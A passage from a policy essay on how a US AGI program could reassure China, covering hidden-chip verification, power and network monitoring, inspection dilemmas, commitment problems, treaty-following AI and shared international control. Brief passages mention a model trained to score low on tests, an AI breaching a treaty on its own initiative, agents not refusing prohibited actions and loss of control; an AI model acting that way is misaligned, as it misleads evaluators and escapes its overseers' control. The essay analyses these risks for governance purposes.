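| Largest training run allowed | Time for 100,000 hidden chips to reach it | Time for 10,000 | Time for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10²⁶ operations | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 10²⁴ operations | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

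If spies or whistleblowers reliably exposed secret sites within six months, a site would need about 16,000 chips to exceed a training limit of 10²⁶ before it was found. Satellites have a fair chance of finding a site that big. Exceeding a limit of 10²⁴ would take only about 160 chips, which would fit in two shipping containers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set their limit at 10²⁴ in a draft agreement led by the United States and China, and they would monitor any group of more than 16 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten count two other proposals that set the limit at 10²⁷. A limit of 10²⁷ is much easier to verify than one of 10²⁴, but it permits training runs a thousand times as large.

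Scher and Thiergart want verification to make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. A state that could otherwise have used 100,000 chips would have to be left with fewer than 1,000. Satellites cannot reliably find as few as 1,000 chips, so verification would have to rely mostly on the registry.

The tolerable number of hidden chips also shrinks as methods improve. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after two years 10,000 hidden chips could do in about a month what had taken them 290 days. A limit on training also doesn't restrict the use of models that already exist. A government with a finished AGI could use its hidden chips to run thousands of copies without any new training.

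### Checking the known chips

Once inspectors know where most chips are, they need to know what those chips are doing. Operators could keep a record of every job. If inspectors can confirm enough of the record, they can add up the confirmed chip-hours and show that too few are left unaccounted for to complete a forbidden training run.

Inspectors can confirm a record by repeating some of the work. The operator saves snapshots of a model during training, and inspectors re-run a randomly chosen stretch from one snapshot to the next. If the results match, the declared training probably happened. A cheater might write code that passes this test while also doing something undeclared, and researchers have yet to develop good tests for such code. The re-run also needs the operator's code and data, so it has to take place in a data center that both countries trust not to leak them, which they would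 have to build.

Power meters could show whether the chips did anything beyond the declared work. But some operations use much less energy than others, so an operator can do the declared work with less energy and use the rest for something else. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested this on an older Nvidia chip. With a meter alone, a cheater could hide work equal to at least 41% of the machine's capacity. When inspectors could also re-run the declared work under known conditions, the most a cheater could hide fell to about 6%.

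That is a large improvement, but 6% of a big data center is still a lot. If the percentages held for the 100,000 chips in the example, a cheater could reach 10²⁶ hidden operations in about 28 days if limited by a meter alone, and in about 200 days if limited by both checks. A data center that appears to comply could therefore be as good a hiding place as a mine. Researchers have started work on newer chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current that an Nvidia H200 draws.

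Limits on the network around the chips might be ready sooner. Chips that train a large model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code. The groups could still serve a chatbot, though handling images or video might be difficult. A cheater would look for training methods that need less communication, and companies have commercial reasons to develop those anyway.

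Inspectors could record the traffic entering and leaving a group of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a way to do this for all of that traffic without a processor that both sides have to trust. Inspectors could compare the fingerprints with the declared work, but they would learn nothing from them about chips outside the monitored group.

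### Controls inside the chips

The most thorough method would build the checks into the hardware. A chip could keep a protected log of its work, or stop working unless an international body renewed its license. For existing chips, Scher and Thiergart describe a small guard processor beside the AI chip in a sealed box. The processor could record what the AI chip does and control which other chips it communicates with. If someone opened the box, the AI chip would destroy itself.

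They think engineers could develop a simple version in one or two years and fit it to existing chips in about another year. Chips with equally strong controls built in might take three to five years. Each country would worry that the other had hidden a backdoor in the guard, and China would have particular reason to, since American companies design many of the best chips. A device that can switch off a rival's computers is also a weapon, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Even then, a defense ministry might refuse to put such a device in its data centers on any terms.

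Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could currently get around both the built-in controls and the external devices. Better engineering could change that, and they outline a plausible solution to every problem they found. But a program that wanted to offer these checks in 2029 would need to start testing them now.

### Testing the models

Chip-hours are only a rough guide to how capable a model is, so China would also want to test American models and would need to know that it was testing the right ones. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that keeps its data secret from everyone and accepts only code that both sides have approved. Such a chip could compute a short fingerprint of the model's weights and confirm that the tested model was the one in daily use.

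Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions of this soon, but not ones that would withstand a major intelligence service. The tests are also immature. A low score could mean that a model is weak, that the testers asked the wrong questions, or that the developer trained it to do badly. The fingerprint matches the tested model only to models the inspectors know about.

### People who know

Most of these technical methods would miss an order to use an existing model against Chinese submarines, but a person who heard the order could report it. Baker and colleagues therefore include whistleblower programs, interviews and ordinary spying as three of their six "layers" of verification. The other three are controls inside chips, network taps, and external sensors such as power meters. Governments could start the first three immediately. Inspectors could also keep track of the few thousand people able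 to do advanced AI or chip work, and should investigate if, for example, fifty of them stopped publishing and moved to the same town.

The methods depend on how many people know a secret and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues do not claim to know how well these methods would work. Even the huge Soviet germ-weapons program went many years without a decisive defector. A secret AGI project might need far fewer people, and fewer still once AI systems did most of the research.

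### When inspection becomes dangerous

Better instruments would not solve the whole problem. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspection must meet two requirements that often conflict. It must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement.

Inspection that deters cheating can also expose military secrets that make an attack more attractive. Suppose a state gains 50 from a secret AGI project if it goes undetected and loses 100 if inspectors find it. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below a third, so inspectors need at least that chance of finding the project. Suppose also that, without secrets from inspections, attacking the inspected state would leave the inspecting state 20 worse off than keeping the agreement. If every ten percentage points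 of detection reveal secrets that make an attack more attractive by 5, an attack becomes worthwhile once the chance of detection passes 40%. In this example, a chance of detection between about 33% and 40% deters both cheating and attack.

If the data centers hold twice as many military secrets, an attack becomes worthwhile once the level of inspection exceeds 20%. No level of inspection is then thorough enough to verify compliance without making an attack worthwhile, even if both countries sincerely want a deal. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that if inspection revealed no secrets, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

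Their main case is Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow it. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. The United States invaded in 2003 and found none. Britain had also resisted inspections between the world wars, for fear that they would expose its military weaknesses. But the great powers of that period did limit their largest warships, which spies could count without inspections.

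AI data centers look more like the difficult cases. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the argument to a US-China agreement on declaring large training runs. The same chips may serve commercial, intelligence and military users. An inspector who checks how a laboratory used them could learn how quickly the country can bring more compute into use and where its bottlenecks are. That information would be useful to a competitor and to anyone choosing targets for the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

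Daley thinks better AI could make this worse. Software that detects a forbidden training run in a stream of data will also detect other things in it, and the inspected country has to worry about what a rival's future models will find in old records. It will then hand over less data, and the added doubt will lead its critics abroad to demand more access. The amount of doubt that a country accepts is a political choice. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, a difference that no instrument could have settled. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

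### Learning only yes or no

An inspector could check whether a training run stayed below 10²⁶ operations without seeing the model. The trusted data center could re-run the sampled work and report only "matches" or "does not match". It could also confirm that a model had no more than an agreed number of weights, or that it scored below an agreed mark on a test, and reveal nothing else. In the 1990s, American, Russian and international experts worked on a similar idea for plutonium from nuclear weapons. Their instruments would measure a closed container and show inspectors only a green or a red light.

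The inspected country has to believe that the device reveals nothing else. Daley proposes letting that country check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed observation planes over one another, had similar rules. As Bucknall and colleagues note, the country being observed could examine the plane beforehand to make sure it carried only approved sensors, or supply its own plane for the flight. For AI, a Chinese team could bring ten identical meters to an American data center. The Americans would pick five at random to take apart and let the Chinese install the others.

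Inspected countries could also move their secrets to sites that stay closed. If the United States did this with its military work, inspectors would have less to steal, but China would want to know what was in the closed data centers. The two countries would then need a rougher check there, such as a limit on electricity or on the number of chips. Even if a rival learned only whether a data center complied, it would also learn where the data center was.

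### The laboratory outside the fence

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a US AGI program set up a separate verification project at a Department of Energy national laboratory. She suggests Sandia, which already works on remote sensing and verification. The project would adapt old methods, such as inspections, and develop new ones, such as controls on chips. Nvidia could help under a defense contract that the government could require it to prioritize. Because the project would not need access to the program's models, it could stay outside the program's secret core, require looser security clearances and include foreign partners.

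This is one of the cheaper ways a program could reassure a rival, and it keeps a later deal possible. It is a weak signal, because a hostile government could also pay for it. It would mean more if Chinese engineers could take part, but Sandia also designs parts of American nuclear weapons, which might put off both the engineers and the Americans who would have to let them in.

American and Soviet weapons scientists have overcome that sort of reluctance before. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but neither country ratified it for years because they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. The Americans wanted to use CORRTEX, which times how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried near the bomb. The Soviets preferred to use seismic waves. According to Lab-to-Lab, an archive on cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories, experts from both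 sides joined the diplomats in Geneva in 1987 and decided to settle the matter by experiment.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear tests. The Soviets measured an American test in Nevada on August 17, and the Americans measured a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on September 14. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* put the cost of the Nevada test at $25 million and quoted an official who said that its only purpose was to demonstrate the monitors. The Soviets also invited the Americans to drill the hole at Semipalatinsk with an American rig. Lab-to-Lab's *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough* recounts that a local reportedly asked whether it was war when a huge American military transport plane landed near the site.

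The United States was also promoting its own verification method, CORRTEX. In a statement held by the Reagan Library (1988), the White House said it hoped the experiment would persuade the Soviets to accept routine use of CORRTEX. In a second statement held there, issued on the day of the Semipalatinsk test, it called the method effective and nonintrusive. The two countries later agreed on verification rules, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

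An AI version could be much cheaper. The United States and China could each train a harmless model in its own data center and secretly run some extra work alongside it. The visiting team would use its meters to estimate the amount of extra computing. The hosts would then reveal the answer, so both sides would learn how good the meters were. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, calls for this kind of mutually trusted development and says that the available methods vary in maturity.

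The comparison is limited because the superpowers in 1988 had agreed on a numerical limit fourteen years earlier and only needed a way to measure compliance. Washington and Beijing have not agreed on any limit for AI. Daley points to an international group of seismologists who developed methods for verifying a complete test ban long before governments were ready to negotiate one. Their work took two decades, but it shows that scientists can begin work on verification before negotiations start.

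### Going first or going together

The United States could open some of its data centers to inspection at once, without a treaty and without asking for anything in return. China would learn more from this than from another speech. In 1986 the Soviet Union, which had suspended its nuclear tests, let private American scientists install seismometers near Semipalatinsk. The Reagan administration went on testing, but Americans now knew that the Soviets would accept foreign instruments on their soil.

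A one-sided offer is weak because the host chooses what to show. If Washington opened five data centers to inspectors, Beijing would wonder whether it was hiding a sixth. The United States would also expose targets and trade secrets without learning anything about China. Such an offer would be hard to defend in Congress, and the next president could easily end it.

Reciprocal inspection gives each government something it would lose by expelling the other's inspectors, but it would take longer to negotiate. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be a greater sacrifice for a closed society, which has more to hide from foreigners and from its own people. Some of what Chinese inspectors would learn in Texas is already in newspapers, but American inspectors might have no other way to learn the same things in Inner Mongolia. The United States might therefore have to offer more visits than it received.

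It would make sense for the United States to go first with something small, such as a commercial data center that does no military work, and to make larger steps depend on matching ones from China. If China refused even a test of meters at a site it chose itself, the United States would still learn something about China's willingness to accept verification.

### What the five questions show

A hostile government could easily offer tours of a few showpiece data centers. It would be less willing to accept a full chip registry and surprise visits to sites its rival chose, unless it was confident that inspectors wouldn't find what it was hiding. A rival therefore learns most from an offer of verification when it helps write the terms.

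China would have a good chance of noticing 100,000 undeclared chips but a poor chance of noticing 1,000. It would probably learn about forbidden military use only from a human source.

Catching a violation in time is harder, because in the example 100,000 chips finish a forbidden training run in 29 days, and a yearly inspection could come eleven months too late. Daley wants monitoring during training and a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, because a model can't be recalled once someone has copied it.

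Inspection can make a breach harder to deny, though it does not punish anyone. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in its own right. China could then respond without first proving what was in a locked building.

No inspection agreement can stop a new president from expelling the inspectors, but their departure would be a warning. North Korea threw out international nuclear inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested its first bomb in October 2006, so other governments had almost four years to respond. If the United States expelled inspectors when its AGI program was close to finishing, China might have only a few weeks.

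## Whether a promise can outlast a decisive lead

A warning that a promise has failed is useful only to a country that can still respond. If American officials expelled Chinese inspectors while the two countries were evenly matched, Beijing could race, bargain or threaten. If they did it after an American AGI program had won a decisive lead, Beijing might have no good options. The argument that promises cannot survive such a lead has five steps:

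1. The program may win a decisive lead.
2. After that, no rival can punish the state that owns it.
3. Its leaders may then gain by breaking their promises.
4. Rivals can work this out in advance.
5. Promises made today therefore do not reassure them.

Even if the president who makes the promise means it, and Beijing believes that, Beijing may still expect a stronger America to behave differently.

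### Why a sincere promise can fail

Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because war is costly for both sides, some peaceful settlement should always leave both better off than fighting. He finds two main reasons why rational governments fail to reach one. They may have reason to misrepresent their own strength or resolve, which is the problem that costly signals address. Or they may understand each other perfectly and still be unable to trust each other to keep the deal.

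Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. When people deal with each other repeatedly, the threat of retaliation normally encourages them to keep their word, but it doesn't deter a gunslinger who can kill the other first.

The same problem can cause preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one while it still can. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders worried about how a more powerful Russia would behave in the Balkans. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing.

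Suppose the United States and China are dividing a prize of 100, which stands for everything they disagree about. If they fight now, China can expect to win 40 and lose 10 to the fighting, for a net of 30. The United States can expect to win 60 and lose 10, for a net of 50. Any peaceful split that gives China between 30 and 50 is better for both than war, so they agree on 40.

Once the American program has a decisive lead, fighting would give China 5 minus 10, or −5, so China would rather accept nothing than fight. It therefore can't credibly threaten to fight if the United States withholds the promised 40, or any other share. Raising the offer to 45 doesn't help, because the United States could withhold that too. To hold back, China needs something worth 30 that it receives before the United States gains its lead and that the United States can't take away later.

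The United States may not have time to compensate China. If the prize arrives at 5 a year over 20 years and a decisive lead is one year away, the United States could give China the entire first year's prize and China would still have only 5 of the 100. Fearon finds preventive attack rational in this situation, because the coming loss of power is large compared with the cost of war. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in all three kinds of commitment problem that Fearon describes.

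Oscar Delaney applies the theory to AI in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*. Countries that break treaties normally lose trade and military partners, but a country with a decisive lead would not need partners.

### How doubt helps

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could show that it would not use AI to threaten other countries' survival. They find this very hard if rivals are sure that the United States will win a decisive lead and exploit it. But China would not be certain of either, and Patell and Guest argue that this makes reassurance much easier, because an assurance then only has to make a rival confident enough not to attack.

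In the example, suppose China gets its 40 unless the lead is decisive and American leaders also break their word, in which case it gets nothing. It should hold back if the chance of both happening is below 25%:

| Chance that the lead is decisive | Chance that leaders then break their word | Chance of both | Value of holding back | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | Fights |
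| 80% | 50% | 40% | 24 | Fights |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 30 | Could go either way |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 36 | Holds back |
| 20% | 100% | 20% | 32 | Holds back |

The last row shows that China could hold back even if it were certain of American bad faith, as long as it doubted that AI would be decisive.

The result depends on how bad betrayal and war would be for China. If China's leaders expected betrayal to take away their government as well as their share, and valued that outcome at −100, they would hold back only if the chance of it was below about 7%. If the harm to China from fighting now were 35 instead of 10, because the war might turn nuclear, the limit would rise back to 25%. Nuclear weapons therefore make a weak promise more acceptable, because they make the alternative worse.

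### Would a lead be decisive?

To dominate a nuclear power, a country would have to be nearly certain of destroying or blocking the other side's missiles. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue that AI may improve the odds but that near-certainty will remain extremely hard to achieve, partly because nobody can rehearse a first strike on the real target. A strike that destroyed 95% of 600 warheads would leave 30. They consider a cyberattack on the networks between leaders and their weapons the most plausible route, since AI can't help a missile reach a bunker 700 meters underground.

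Delaney is more worried, and estimates a greater than 50% chance that a country would gain a decisive lead if it alone had superintelligence. Nobody can test that estimate. The skeptics' case is stronger for AI that only somewhat exceeds today's than for a superintelligence that could invent weapons no one has thought of.

A close follower would also make dominance harder. *Against racing to AGI* imagines AI advancing through numbered levels, where a country with level 30 AI might defeat one stuck at level 15 but not necessarily one at level 29. A big gap may be hard to open because followers can train their models on the leader's outputs or steal the leader's weights. The paper rates AI companies' security at two to three on a five-level scale, where only level five would stop a top-priority operation by a major state.

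An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could open a large gap anyway. The paper argues that such speed also makes people more likely to lose control of the AI, and a government that has lost control doesn't have a lead. That is a good reason for the United States not to rush, but it would do little to reassure China.

A national program would probably have much better security than a company, which would weaken the skeptics' case. The harder it is to steal the weights, the further behind China is likely to fall, and the more it has to rely on American promises.

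Even a decisive lead might be temporary. Patell and Guest point out that a promise then has to last only until the rival catches up. But a state that expects to lose its lead also has a reason to use it quickly. In an appendix, they consider a government so worried about being overtaken that it would rather fight an early war than gain a lead and not use it.

### Would leaders want to cheat?

The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years and did not use it to conquer the Soviet Union. This is some evidence of restraint, though the United States had few bombs and would have faced a huge Soviet army in Europe. AGI might also reduce the temptation to conquer, because a country whose economy was growing explosively would have little need to seize anyone else's wealth. Patell and Guest suggest that Americans may prefer outgrowing rivals to ruling them by force.

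Leaders can also break a promise with good intentions. An American president who sincerely feared that a Chinese laboratory was about to lose control of its AI might order China to shut the laboratory down, despite having promised to respect China's sovereignty. The president could see this as saving lives in both countries.

Patell and Guest give two reasons why present conduct is a poor guide to future conduct. Power may grow so much that penalties which look large today become trivial. Intentions may also change, because new people take office or because power changes the people already there. Delaney hopes that better lie detection could show whether leaders intend to keep a treaty. That would help with the leaders who sign it, but it couldn't show what their successors will want.

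Gestures that require sacrifice don't solve this problem, since a hostile government will make them too. In Patell and Guest's formal model, a penalty works if it applies only when the government breaks its word and exceeds what the government gains by doing so. In their example, the United States gains 40 by keeping China's share, so the penalty would have to exceed 40. Voters are unlikely to impose such a penalty for a broken promise to China, especially if breaking it made them richer.

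### The case that winning is a trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the United States shouldn't want to win a race to superintelligence. People who favor a race assume that the winner gets a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both points and argue that these assumptions make the race self-defeating.

The first danger is that China would attack the project before it succeeded, which is the concern behind mutual assured AI malfunction. China would hold off only if it didn't understand what was happening, if the project stayed secret, or if it thought it could win. But if China didn't understand, the United States would have no need to race. A project of this size would be hard to keep secret. And if China had a good chance of winning, the American lead would be too short to leave time for safety work.

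The second danger is losing control of the AI. It would have to improve extremely fast to outrun every rival, and the faster it improves, the less time engineers have to learn how to control it. The third danger is domestic, because whoever controls an AI that can defeat the Chinese military may also be able to defeat Congress and the courts. This makes promises to rivals even less reliable, since the officials who made them might lose power to the people who run the AI.

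Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", in which each state would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do so. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11% likely to do the same, so even quite poor verification would be enough.

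The 11% threshold depends heavily on the low value assigned to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, no amount of trust would make holding back the better choice. A president who believed that American engineers could control superintelligence, and that American institutions would survive it, might well set the value above 10.

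*Against racing to AGI* reaches a weaker result from similar concerns. It starts with payoffs that a supporter of racing might use: 4 for racing alone, 3 each if neither state races, 2 each if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. It then lowers the payoff for both racing from 2 to 1, because of the danger of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the lead may not be decisive. Racing alone is then no better than mutual restraint. With these payoffs, a state that was certain its rival would race should still race, but the paper argues that no rival is certain to race and that a state makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself.

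These arguments are a good reason not to start a national AGI program, but they don't show how such a program could reassure rival states. Katzke and Futerman agree with much of the objection and write that no realistic commitment can outweigh a state's survival. They rely on checking that nobody builds superintelligence, which would be of little use to a government that had already started building it.

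### Changing what a breach can achieve

Fearon suggests a way out that doesn't depend on good faith. A rising state can give away some of its new strength, because that may save it from attack. European powers did something similar when they let their neighbors make compensating gains after one of them had acquired territory. Several proposed remedies for AGI follow this logic, but they differ in what they require:

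| Remedy | What the rival must be able to check | What it assumes about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moving in small steps | Each exchange, and how fast the program is advancing | Progress is gradual enough to leave time to react |
| Leaving the rival's deterrent intact | Sensors, defenses and cyberweapons that threaten it | No unexpected way around the deterrent |
| Sharing control | That no partner has a secret copy or a second project | The AI obeys the partners jointly, not just one of them |
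| AI that obeys treaties | Every capable system and its successors | The AI reliably refuses its own government |

Gradual concessions can prevent an attack if power shifts slowly. Suppose the value to China of fighting falls steadily from 30 to 0 over six years. The United States could give China 5 each year in a form it can't take back, and China would never do better by attacking. If the whole shift came in one month, the United States would have to hand over all 30 at once. Fearon finds that bargaining over strategic territory breaks down only when the smallest possible transfer causes a large jump in military power. A sudden intelligence explosion would be such a jump, so slower development makes promises easier to keep and accidents less likely.

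Leaving China's deterrent intact addresses the second step of the objection, that nobody could punish the leader. If the United States would lose 1,000 from retaliation, even a 10% chance of it would make the expected loss from an attack 100, far more than the possible gain of 40. This works even if American AI obeys every order and the next president is hostile. But nuclear threats are believable only when survival is at stake. China would not start a nuclear war over an undelivered shipment of medicines, so its missiles could protect its independence but not its share of the benefits.

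Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could also keep many of its AI chips abroad, in a place it doesn't control, and use them over the internet. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Unlike money in escrow, the chips would never have to be returned, so the United States couldn't wait to get them back and then attack. A country with a decisive lead might capture them by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

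### AI that refuses to break a treaty

If future governments do most of their work through AI, a state might bind itself to a promise by constraining its AI. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes autonomous AI agents that follow their government's instructions except where these would breach a particular treaty. The two countries would agree on the text, and each would build its agents to obey it. If the United States had promised not to disable China's nuclear command system, its AI would refuse any president's order to do so.

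An official who receives an illegal order may resign, leak it or worry about going to prison. Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that an obedient AI without legal limits would do none of these things, and that machines are more likely than people to comply when asked to cheat. Replacing officials with such AI would remove one of the ordinary obstacles to breaking a treaty. The AI could also cheat on its own initiative because it judged that this would help, and the government might then be unable to prove that it hadn't ordered the breach. *Law-Following AI 3* similarly argues that when two organizations act through AI, neither will want to sign an agreement if the other can't show that its AI will comply.

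Treaty-following AI could also reduce inspectors' need to read a government's orders, since they could check the AI instead. But China would have to worry about private copies, as it would with published rules. Patell and Guest note that someone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo many of the methods that make it refuse requests.

A treaty-following AI might help build a successor that doesn't follow treaties. It could refuse to work on any successor without the same restriction, but every later generation would have to keep that restriction too. The AI could also do legitimate research that leads to a weapon, which a person or an older computer could use. A research ban broad enough to prevent this might rule out much of medicine and engineering.

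Today's systems are not close to this standard. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* found that AI agents mostly did not refuse actions that their developers' policies prohibited. Resisting a determined government that has full access to the model and plenty of time would be much harder than following a usage policy.

The AI would also need accurate information. An American official could feed it false evidence of a Chinese attack to convince it that a first strike was lawful self-defense. Simpler limits are harder to get around with false information. Patell and Guest compare a weapon that may fire only after an attack with one that switches itself off inside another country's airspace. The second weapon needs only its own location to apply its limit.

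A promise that outlasts a decisive lead could be dangerous too. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI could let an institution pursue fixed goals for millions of years. That would answer the objection that promises do not last, but a badly written treaty would last just as long. An AI that nobody can instruct to break a treaty may also be impossible to correct. Even if a clause allowed both governments to amend the text together, they would depend on the AI to recognize a genuine amendment.

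### Shared control as the alternative

Several countries could own the AGI program together and each hold part of what it needs to run, instead of trusting one country's promises. The philosopher William MacAskill sketches such a project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), modeled on Intelsat, an international organization that ran communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They would ban frontier training runs outside the project and hire one or more companies to build the AI.

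The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Half the computing would take place outside the United States. Leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centers with a kill switch. If the technology allowed it, the founders would each hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could use them.

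These arrangements would make it harder for an American president to break a promise, because the president would need Japan's or Germany's cooperation, not just its approval. But if American staff secretly copied the decrypted weights, the other founders' pieces would be useless. Half the computing would also still be on American soil, where soldiers might disconnect a kill switch before anyone used it.

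MacAskill presumes that the United States would refuse to accept China as a founder, but China could join later. The founders would hold 67% of the shares, just over the two-thirds needed for a major decision, so China couldn't block something all nine founders wanted even if it bought every share on offer. If China stayed outside and stopped its own frontier training, it would receive a small share of the profits, access to some models and a commitment that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. This would be another promise from a group that might have a decisive lead, but several governments would have to agree to break it.

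Forethought lists other drawbacks. A project run by several governments might make slow or incompetent decisions, and more members would give spies more opportunities. Concentrating development in one project could make power easier to abuse than if several companies competed. MacAskill would also fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be, to put the project far enough ahead to be able to pause. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, and it would also hasten the lead that China fears.

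The joint US-China laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose would protect China better, but MacAskill's design is easier to imagine Washington accepting, mainly because it leaves Washington in charge. MacAskill's design solves more of the commitment problem for America's allies than for China.

### What Ukraine was promised

On December 5, 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum with Ukraine. When the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,900 of its strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, more than Britain, France and China had combined. Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia and to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a country without nuclear weapons.

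In return, the three countries promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders, and not to use force or economic pressure against it. They would consult if questions arose about these commitments. They would also ask the UN Security Council to help if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons, but they did not promise to defend it.

Part of the bargain worked. Under an agreement from January 1994, Russia supplied fuel for Ukrainian power stations as the warheads left, so each side could stop if the other did. By the time the last warheads reached Russia in 1996, Ukraine had received fuel but had no way to enforce the promises it had been given.

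Russia reaffirmed the assurances in a joint statement with the United States in December 2009. Just over four years later, its troops seized Crimea, and it sent fighters and weapons into eastern Ukraine. President Vladimir Putin suggested that the revolution in Kyiv had created a new state to which Russia had made no such commitments. Russia did not attend the consultations Ukraine requested and used its veto in the Security Council. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions but at first sent no weapons. In February 2022, Russia launched a full-scale invasion.

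The case is discouraging because Russia broke its promise without having a decisive lead. Other countries could punish it, and did, and the Ukrainian army could fight back. Russia had also kept the promise for twenty years, through several changes of government in Moscow and Kyiv, so a long record of compliance did not prove that the promise was safe.

The comparison has limits. Moscow had kept control of the codes needed to launch the missiles, so Ukraine gave up something less useful than a working deterrent. Ukraine would have needed time and money to take control of the weapons, and both Russia and the United States were pressing it to give them up. In terms of the example, its chance of doing well by refusing may have been far below 30.

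China's position is stronger than Ukraine's was. Nobody proposes that it give up its missiles in return for American assurances about AGI, and as long as the missiles work, it can punish an attack in a way Ukraine could not. A country without nuclear weapons that gave up its own AI project would be more like Ukraine. But if American AI could disable China's missiles in place, China would be as exposed as Ukraine was, even though it had never agreed to give anything up.

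## Legal form and how Beijing reads American promises

The United States never submitted the Budapest Memorandum to the Senate as a treaty. American negotiators also insisted on the word "assurances" rather than "guarantees", because a guarantee would have implied a duty to defend Ukraine. A president who made China a promise about AGI would face a similar choice of form, which would determine who could withdraw the promise, how quickly, and whether Beijing would notice.

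### Ranking the legal forms

The table runs from the form that is easiest to undo to the hardest:

| Form | Who can undo it | How fast | What a rival would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech or joint statement | The president or a successor | At once | A public reversal, but not quiet neglect |
| Executive order | The president or a successor | Within a day | A published revocation, but not a secret directive that contradicts the order |
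| Treaty | Probably the president alone | After a notice period, often 6 or 12 months | The formal notice |
| Agreement approved by Congress | Perhaps the president alone, but only Congress can repeal the law that carries it out | The notice period, then months or years for the law | The notice and the vote |
| Condition in the law that funds the program | Congress and the president together, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto | Usually months, but a condition in an annual budget lapses unless Congress renews it | The debate and the vote, unless the condition is classified |

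Beijing closely watches even the weakest form of American assurance. In February 2025 the State Department deleted from a fact sheet the sentence saying that the United States does not support Taiwan independence, and China protested within days. According to Xinhua, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the United States does not support Taiwan independence. The United States could drop that assurance as easily as it deleted the sentence.

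An executive order is only a little stronger. The Congressional Research Service's guide *Executive Orders* notes that a later president can generally revoke any order, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI.

A treaty is a less durable assurance than most people would expect. Two-thirds of the Senate must consent before the United States can join one, but the Constitution does not say who can end it. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (2018) explains that presidents normally ended treaties together with Congress or the Senate in the 19th century, but that acting alone became the norm during the 20th. When President Carter ended the defense treaty with Taiwan to establish relations with Beijing, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed in 1979 without deciding whether Carter had the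 power to end the treaty. China benefited from that decision, so its diplomats know how easily a president can drop a treaty.

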